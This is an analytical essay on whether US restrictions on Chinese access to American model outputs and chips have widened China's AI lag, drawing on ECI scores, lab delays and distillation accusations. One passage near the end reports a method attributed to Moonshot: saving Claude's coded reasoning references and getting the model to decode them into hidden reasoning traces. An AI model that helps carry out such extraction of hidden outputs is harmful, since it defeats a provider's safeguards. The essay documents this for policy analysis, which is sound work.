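Both companies are measuring their own defences and have reasons to report success. Still, the reductions they report are much larger than any that the earlier restrictions are known to have achieved. If the lag depends heavily on access to US model outputs, it should have begun to lengthen in autumn 2026.

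### The ECI gap before and after

SCSP estimated the American lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index by reading scores off Epoch AI's chart. The lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, it was 5 points, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

The lead was thus very small six months after OpenAI blocked Chinese traffic and four months after it released o1 with hidden reasoning. The increase during 2025 looks more like the effect of a restriction, because the switch to summarised reasoning and Anthropic's ownership rule both fall within that period. The scores in Epoch AI's table show how the lead grew.

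| Date in 2025 | Best American model | Best Chinese model | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | o3, 146.8 | R1 (May version), 141.8 | 5.0 |
| 25 July | Grok 4, 147.4 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 August | GPT-5, 150.0 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 145.3 | 4.7 |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro, 150.3 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 5.1 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro, 154.0 | Qwen3-Max, 145.3 | 8.7 |

The lead jumped from 5.1 to 8.7 points in one day because Google released Gemini 3 Pro. The release did not change how long Chinese labs had taken to match older scores, and restrictions on Chinese access are not needed to explain the jump.

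But Chinese progress did slow. The best Chinese score rose by about 6 points between January and July, or roughly one a month, and then hardly moved for the rest of the year. If it had kept rising at the earlier pace for another four months, the US lead in November would have been about 5 points instead of 8.7. By mid-December, no Chinese model in the table had matched o3, which was eight months old.

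The ownership rule can't have started this pause, because the best Chinese score stopped rising in late July and Anthropic announced the rule in September. The switch to summarised reasoning in May fits the timing better. A shortage of chips could also explain it. The US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, before reversing the decision in July, and American labs were putting more computing power into RL at the same time, which a lab short of chips would find hard to match. It's also possible that there was no real pause, because Qwen3-Max's score is uncertain enough that its true level could have been several points above 145.3.

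Kimi K3's score supports that last explanation, or at least suggests that whatever held Chinese labs back was temporary. The rise from 145.3 in July 2025 to 158 in July 2026 is almost 13 points in a year, slightly faster than in early 2025. Providers tightened their safeguards during those months, but Chinese labs also collected far more outputs than before. The rise is therefore weak evidence of how they would do without those outputs.

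The American lead grew from 2.2 points in July 2025 to 8.7 that November, then shrank to 5, so whether it grew or shrank over the period depends on the starting date.

### How large an effect would have to be

A real effect of two months could easily be invisible in a series like this. Epoch AI's estimates of the lag range from four months to 14, so it varies a lot for reasons that have nothing to do with any one restriction. If individual lags have a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between the average before a restriction and the average after it is:

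$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{before}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{after}}}}$$

With an invented but plausible standard deviation (*s*) of three months, and five independent cases on each side of a restriction in which a Chinese model matched an American frontier score, the standard error is 1.9 months. The restriction's effect on the lag would need to be almost four months to exceed two standard errors. Detecting a two-month effect by the same standard would take 18 cases on each side, and new restrictions have been introduced well before that many frontier models were released.

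The effect of access restrictions also takes time to appear. After Anthropic closes a lab's account, the lab can still train on the Claude outputs it has already collected. Those outputs gradually become less useful as the lab's own model improves and newer American models learn to do things the outputs don't show. If a training run takes three months and the release takes some time to prepare, few models trained after the October safeguards would come out before early 2027.

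It is too early to judge whether access restrictions have lengthened the lag. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier at release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64. This comparison may not show how Moonshot fared after American companies shut it out, because Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, just over three weeks after Anthropic reported its results, and could have collected most of the data much earlier.

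### The delay to GLM-5.5

The most direct evidence is a Reuters report of 26 November 2026 that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times carried the report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter said that Z.AI had planned to release the model that month. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay.

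The source's account is better evidence than a change in the ECI gap because it links a specific delay to a specific cause. It also fits the timing of Anthropic's October announcement. But it rests on one anonymous person, and a lab that misses a deadline may prefer to blame its American rivals. GLM-5.5 also has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's GLM-5.4, and a model of that size can run late for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

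Safeguards have also caused only a fairly short delay so far. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, which would have been one to two months late, and safeguards account for only part of that delay. The source expected the new chip rule, described below, to cause any further delay into 2027.

A late model from Z.AI doesn't necessarily lengthen the Chinese lag, either. The lag depends on the best Chinese model, currently Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a delay to GLM-5.5 lengthens it only if GLM-5.5 would have been better. Z.AI also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and says a new design lets that model match ones with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the company has already delivered some of what it wanted from GLM-5.5.

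A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had begun to distill Google's and Meta's latest models instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). The report does not name the models, and none of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

If the substitutes are nearly as good, a block by two providers would delay Moonshot by the time needed to switch and slightly reduce quality. Moonshot would lose much less than the full value of distillation, because it would still be distilling American models. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ was a better teacher model for maths than the stronger R1, which suggests that the loss of quality could be very small. The GLM-5.5 delay is limited as a test for the same reason, since it can show the effect of losing some access, while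 the counterfactual lag assumes losing all of it.

### The chip rule of November 2026

Reuters also reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The same article discusses American model outputs, but the forecast does not cover how long Moonshot would take without them.

The forecast concerns a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. Chinese labs had been renting American chips abroad, which let them use the chips without importing them. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that a supplier now needs an export licence to send American chips to a data centre outside the United States if it provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 H100s or 330 B200s, both advanced Nvidia chips.

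DeepSeek's V3 illustrates how low that threshold is. The H800s that DeepSeek used compute about as fast as H100s, so the 2,788,000 GPU-hours it reported would take 750 H100s about 155 days instead of 57. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba used more than four times as much computation for Qwen3-Max, which would take the same 750 chips almost two years. A lab could divide its work among several data centres, or a supplier might obtain a licence, so the rule doesn't amount to the complete loss of access in Moonshot's forecast.

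A longer interval between releases lengthens the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last one. The wait for the next release adds half the interval on average, so for a country with a single leading lab:

$$\text{average lag} = \text{lag at release} + \frac{\text{interval between releases}}{2}$$

A lab that is two months behind at each release is five months behind on average if it releases a model every six months, and eight months behind if it releases one every 12 months. The extra three months would come entirely from the slower schedule. An analyst who saw the increase in the 2027 data could easily attribute it to the October safeguards, since the chip rule followed Anthropic's announcement by only 38 days.

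Other companies' delays suggest that chips already matter. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. In the same article, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research attributes the slowdown in Chinese AI development to American export controls. Tencent is not among the companies that the American agencies or Anthropic accuse of distillation, though it may still distill. If it relies less on American outputs than the accused companies do, its delay is a sign that Chinese labs would have slowed down even without restrictions on access to American models.

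Comparing Moonshot with Z.AI could help separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the safeguards. Constantin reports that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models, whereas Z.AI has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. The chip rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more. If both labs slow equally, the safeguards are more likely to be the cause. The comparison would be imperfect because Reuters' source says the chip rule could also delay GLM-5.5, and Moonshot may have found better substitutes for Claude than Z.AI has.

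### Models whose outputs were not for sale

American companies sometimes announce a model without selling general access to it. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, mainly for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Chinese labs could read about what Mythos did, but they could not buy its outputs, even through an ordinary reseller. If distillation is important, Chinese labs should take longer to match a model like this than to match one that anyone can use.

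The period without access was probably too short to show whether restrictions lengthen the lag. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 in June, about two months after announcing Mythos, and Chinese labs usually need longer than that to match a model even when they can collect its outputs. After June, a lab could distill similar skills from Fable 5. Anthropic could also have used Mythos to help train its public models, in which case some of Mythos's capabilities would have reached Chinese labs indirectly.

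Cybersecurity allows a longer comparison, because American companies withhold some of these skills even from paying customers. Epoch AI's 2026 estimates put open-weight models two or three months further behind on cybersecurity than on general ability, which is consistent with labs learning more slowly when they can't collect examples. Kimi K3's poor result on ExploitBench, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, is also consistent with this explanation.

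Other evidence doesn't support the idea that access restrictions have lengthened the lag. AISI found that the lag on cybersecurity had shrunk by July, while providers were tightening their safeguards. Anthropic says that Z.AI distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, which would mean that providers had not fully withheld them. Advanced cyberattacks may also be harder to learn, with or without distillation.

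A better test would follow many abilities. For each, analysts would record when an American model first showed it, when customers could first collect examples of it, and when a Chinese model matched it on a held-out test. A limited release of six months or more would be especially informative if Chinese labs could get neither that model's outputs nor those of a comparable one. If the labs matched it as quickly as they match public models, distillation would be worth little at the frontier. Keeping models private could still lengthen the lag, because the labs could not study what those models do and use that to decide what to build.

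### Data that would settle the question

Estimating the effect of the 2026 safeguards requires records that different parties hold. Providers know roughly how much output each lab collected each week. The labs know which outputs they trained on, when they had planned to release models and how much computing power they had. Evaluators could test every new model on the same unpublished questions. An analyst with all of this information could check whether the labs that lost the most data fell furthest behind their own plans, after allowing for the loss of chips.

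Chinese labs are unlikely to share their records, but a provider could run an experiment without those records. It might choose 20 narrow skills of similar difficulty, such as programming in 20 uncommon languages, and pick ten at random. For accounts it suspects of distillation, it would block or degrade its answers on those ten skills and answer normally on the other ten. It would then test the labs' next open-weight models on all 20.

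Chips, staff and RL would on average help both groups of skills equally, so a smaller improvement in the protected group would be good evidence of what the outputs had contributed. The evidence could still be weaker if the labs got the missing examples from another provider, or if skills carried over between the groups, as when a model that learns one programming language gets better at others. The provider would also have to let suspected distillers keep collecting half the material, which Anthropic and OpenAI have spent most of 2026 trying to prevent.

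## Which Chinese labs depend on distillation, and whether it brings them to the frontier

Losing access to American outputs would hurt some Chinese labs more than others. Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, argued in June 2026 that a lab's need for distillation depends on how much good data it has, which depends on who owns the lab. In his account, independent labs such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun distill because they are short of data. He says labs inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen, Xiaomi's MiMo, ByteDance's Seed and Tencent's Hunyuan, need distillation less because they can use data from the rest of the business, as Google's Gemini team can use YouTube.

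Xu had recently visited most of the leading Chinese labs. He found no Chinese equivalent of Scale or Surge, the American firms that pay software engineers and consultants to write and grade training examples. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their quality too poor to be worth the money.

### Independent labs and labs inside large companies

Xu's post does not mention Anthropic's letter of 10 June about Alibaba. He assumed Anthropic would already have named the large companies' labs if it had caught them distilling. By September, Anthropic had named two of his four examples and called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had measured.

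| Lab | Xu's category | Anthropic accuses it | US agencies accuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot | Independent | Yes | Yes |
| MiniMax | Independent | Yes | Yes |
| Z.AI | Independent | Yes | Yes |
| StepFun | Independent | No | Yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Large company | Yes | Yes |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | Large company | Yes | No |
| ByteDance (Seed) | Large company | No | No |
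| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Large company | No | No |

All five independent labs face at least one accusation, compared with two of the four large-company labs. Xu would expect this difference, but it could easily be chance. If the two unaccused labs were picked at random from the nine, both would be large-company labs one time in six. Alibaba's high exchange count also doesn't prove that it needs Claude more than Moonshot does, because a bigger company can afford to send more requests.

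A large company's own data may not be enough, as Xiaomi's case suggests. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its customers' coding sessions with its MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude to get better training examples. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model partly to collect more sessions. Xiaomi had plenty of realistic requests but still wanted another model's answers. Data from phones or videos would be even less help in training a coding agent.

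The independent labs may also have more sources of data than Xu thinks. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats an unverified story from several people in Beijing. In the story, an American lab pays a supplier about $10 million for exclusive access to a set of examples for one or two months. Labs such as Z.AI and MiniMax then buy part of the set for $1 million to $2 million. The people in Beijing said that buying the examples worked better than distillation, although some labs did both.

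If the story is true, it could also explain a steady lag. Mahmood told Congress that distillation would naturally keep Chinese models a consistent few months behind. Chinese labs would lag in the same way if they waited for the exclusive period to end, then bought the data and trained on it, without using any American model outputs.

Xu's categories partly overlap, since Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, Tencent and the delivery company Meituan (Fortune, 2026). Their investment does not necessarily give Moonshot access to their data, though. Xu also predicted that losing distillation would hurt independent labs most. The setbacks that Reuters attributed to safeguards in November were at Z.AI and Moonshot, which fits his prediction, but two cases are weak evidence.

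### ByteDance's ban

ByteDance is the most useful comparison because it reportedly chose not to distill. The best account is by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, summarised in Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. In April 2023, ByteDance began checking how its engineers used OpenAI's API, and soon barred GPT-generated text from its models' training data. It later compared samples of its models' outputs with GPT's, partly to catch data workers who had secretly used GPT.

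Luo writes that researchers in ByteDance's Seed lab reopened the question of distillation at least three times. The first debate followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025. The second came about a year later, when American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which ByteDance could not buy. The third came after Moonshot released Kimi K3. This time the researchers suggested distilling only open-weight models, which they could run on ByteDance's own servers without false accounts. The company's founder, Zhang Yiming, refused, and Seed then wrote an explicit rule against it.

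TechNode (2026) is more cautious. It reports that Zhang told Seed in July that it would not rely on distillation even if it temporarily fell behind, but notes that the original report of the meeting did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, and ByteDance, which has had years of trouble with Washington over TikTok, would benefit if people believed them. Lee and colleagues' tests give the accounts some independent support, since ByteDance's Doubao resembled GPT-4o less than its main Chinese rivals did.

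The debates are evidence against Xu's argument, because researchers at a company with plenty of data still wanted a teacher model. They hoped its outputs would make up for their lack of chips and save them from exploring approaches that others had already tested.

ByteDance may have weakened its coding model by abstaining from distillation. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* reports that the model has done worse than Z.AI's GLM 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, although both companies are far smaller than ByteDance. If ByteDance had the people and chips to match them, distillation could be a large advantage.

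But ByteDance differs from its rivals in other ways. It has put a lot of effort into video generation, where it is among the world leaders, and its main chatbot had 345 million monthly users by March 2026. Its best language models rarely appear on international leaderboards, so nobody has a good estimate of how many months behind they are. The ban also covers Chinese teacher models, so any disadvantage to ByteDance comes from having no outside teacher at all, which is probably a bigger disadvantage than losing only the American ones.

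### What could have gone into Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. He presented no evidence that Fable 5's outputs were used to train Kimi K3, according to Chow (2026) in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. The September advisory repeated the accusation.

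Kimi K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about 18 of those days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company released the model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied to the accusation by joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Xian left out the three days in June. His joke also treats the accusation as a claim that all the training happened in that time. Kratsios didn't need to claim that much, because a lab can add a new teacher model's outputs near the end of training.

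Moonshot would have had time to collect enough text. Anthropic attributes at least 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot between May and July, or about 250,000 a day. If Moonshot had sent all that traffic to Fable 5, the three days in June would have produced about 750,000 exchanges, nearly as many as the 800,000 examples in R1's main round of supervised fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can be quick as well. DeepSeek's cluster could have finished all of V3's reported post-training in about two and a half hours. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as V3 and probably needed much more post-training, but a short final round could still have taken days rather than months. Pre-training could not have fitted in the time available, since even V3's took 54 days. Fable 5's outputs might have improved Kimi K3's coding or polished its answers, but they can't be the main source of its general ability.

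There is little public evidence that Moonshot used Fable 5 even in this limited way. Anthropic's September report describes only one distillation campaign involving Fable, by Z.AI. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.AI tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found that the safeguards made its attempts less effective, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. In the ten days of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic describes in most detail, the vast majority of requests went to Opus. Anthropic presents its cases as examples, so Moonshot could also have used Fable 5. The US agencies may have seen records that Anthropic did not describe.

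Earlier access is an even less likely explanation. Selected organisations had been using a related model, Mythos Preview, since April, but Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill that model.

Distillation from older teacher models explains more of Kimi K3's capabilities. According to The Next Web, the agencies accuse Moonshot of collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT models starting in mid-2025. That would have given Moonshot a year to use them at every stage of K3's training.

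Anthropic says Moonshot also found a way to obtain Opus's hidden reasoning. When Claude answers through the API, it returns a coded reference that the software uses to retrieve Claude's reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full traces. Months of such traces would have helped Kimi K3 far more than a couple of weeks of Fable 5's answers. CSET notes that China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation outright, but also said that companies in both countries commonly distill models.

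Kratsios also accused Moonshot at the same time of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If he was right about both, the more the chips contributed to Kimi K3's success, the less of it needs to be attributed to distillation. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that Moonshot's launch announcement acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

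### Second-hand distillation

CNAS points out that gains from American models spread when Chinese labs distill one another. One lab can train an open-weight model on Claude's outputs, and others can then train on that model's outputs without contacting Anthropic. Labs can also buy Claude transcripts from resellers, as SenseTime did. They might also distill Claude by accident. While Moonshot was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude, a developer who paid for Kimi's outputs as training data could have received Claude's instead.

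Comparisons between Chinese labs can be misleading because a lab can benefit from American outputs second-hand, by training on another Chinese lab's model. Suppose Claude's outputs save one lab three months, and a second lab saves two months by training on the first lab's model. An analyst comparing them would find a difference of only one month and may conclude that American outputs hardly matter. ByteDance is a better comparison than most because its reported ban on distillation would stop second-hand gains too.

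It also makes access restrictions harder to enforce. If one lab keeps its access and publishes a good model, the labs that lost theirs can still learn from it, but later, because each step requires its own round of data collection and training.

Labs can also share progress without distillation. AI Proem's sources claimed that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 are built on DeepSeek's V3 models, and that some labs prefer to wait for DeepSeek's next release instead of doing their own frontier pre-training. AI Proem did not verify these claims. According to NVIDIA's description of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot started from its own K2 base model and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens, so it may have borrowed DeepSeek's design but did not simply fine-tune DeepSeek's model.

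### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Xu once suggested to Nathan Lambert that the United States might want to let some distillation continue. Xu reasoned that a student model can never become more capable than its teacher, so China would always stay behind if it relied on distillation. But Xu immediately added that people build the models, and resourceful people can surpass their teachers.

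Lambert disagrees with the claim about models. In Interconnects, he calls it unlikely that distillation would take a Chinese model past the American frontier, but he compares ruling it out to saying that Claude Sonnet could never beat Claude Opus, when Sonnet once did. The comparison is imperfect because the unreleased versions of Opus that Sonnet learned from may have been better than the public version it beat. Anthropic also had access to its teacher model's full output probabilities, which Chinese labs don't have.

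The Western open models are better examples. Llama-Nemotron outperformed R1, and Inkling outperformed Kimi K2.5 on most tests, after training only on text from their teacher models and then undergoing their own further training.

Passing the teacher is not the same as reaching the frontier, because the frontier moves while the student is in training. If the frontier rises by *v* points a month and the student appears *L* months after a teacher that was then the best model, the student draws level only if

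$$\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score} \geq v \times L$$

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* estimates that Anthropic's models, excluding Mythos Preview, have been gaining about 18 ECI points a year, or 1.5 a month. At that rate, a student model released four months after its teacher must score six points higher than the teacher to match Anthropic's newest models. The best Chinese score rose by about six points in the first half of 2025.

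The lab has to find those extra points elsewhere. Epoch AI similarly argues that distillation and copied ideas help a lab catch up, but only its own innovations can put it ahead. Distillation could still contribute to a Chinese lead, because a lab that is almost level can overtake with a smaller breakthrough than one that is a year behind.

Epoch doubts that labs with little computing power will innovate faster than their richer rivals. Testing new ideas takes a lot of chips. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch quotes Tang Jie of Z.AI, who suggested that the gap between China and the United States might be widening.

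Lambert sees distillation partly as a substitute for chips. Chinese labs have money but cannot buy enough GPUs, and he thinks it is far easier to get into a banned API than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. He expects the largest gains in skills for which a lab has not yet built its own training process. Distillation would then help a lab fill gaps in its abilities more than take the lead. But he does not consider distillation crucial or think its effect on the lag is easy to measure.

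Chinese models are close behind the frontier on average, but have reached it in some narrow skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 in front-end coding and was about level with it at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently chips run. Better kernels let a lab run more experiments on the same chips, so catching up in this skill could help Moonshot catch up in others. These results don't show how much Moonshot learned from Claude.

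### Models that nobody outside can query

A lab can distill only models it can query, so it can distill an unreleased model's abilities only through public models. The analysis of Kimi K3 suggests that Fable 5 was probably distilled from Mythos Preview. If so, Chinese labs could learn some of Mythos Preview's abilities from Fable 5 once it was released, but only those that Fable 5 had acquired and would use in answering their queries.

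The lag in public releases can therefore differ from the lag between the best models inside each country's labs:

$$\text{internal lag} = \text{measured lag} + \text{time US labs hold models} - \text{time Chinese labs hold models}$$

Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although this may not have been the version the company announced in April. Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score as the estimate for Mythos Preview, reached the public on 9 June, 105 days after staff got access to Mythos Preview. If the measured lag is four months and the Chinese lab holds its own model for 30 days before release, the internal lag would be about six and a half months. Mythos Preview was unusual because of its cybersecurity skills, so the difference between the internal and measured lags may usually be smaller.

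A lag can also be measured backward or forward. Most estimates measure it backward, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. The forward lag is the time the follower will need to match the leader's best current model, so it has to be a forecast. The July analysis of Kimi K3 put the model about five months behind by the backward measure, but forecast that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it.

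That forecast may have overestimated the delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, on Raschka's chosen index in early November, seven months after the announcement. The forecast used the ECI, on which Chinese models have generally looked further behind, so the two are not directly comparable.

Xu thinks delaying or limiting American releases would change little, because not every Chinese lab needs to distill. But a lab that keeps a model to itself can still use it to write code, run experiments and create training data for the next one. In April, Epoch AI described the benefit to American labs' research as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, American labs could pull further ahead even if their advantage in chips doesn't grow, and the measured lag would not reflect this until they released the resulting models.
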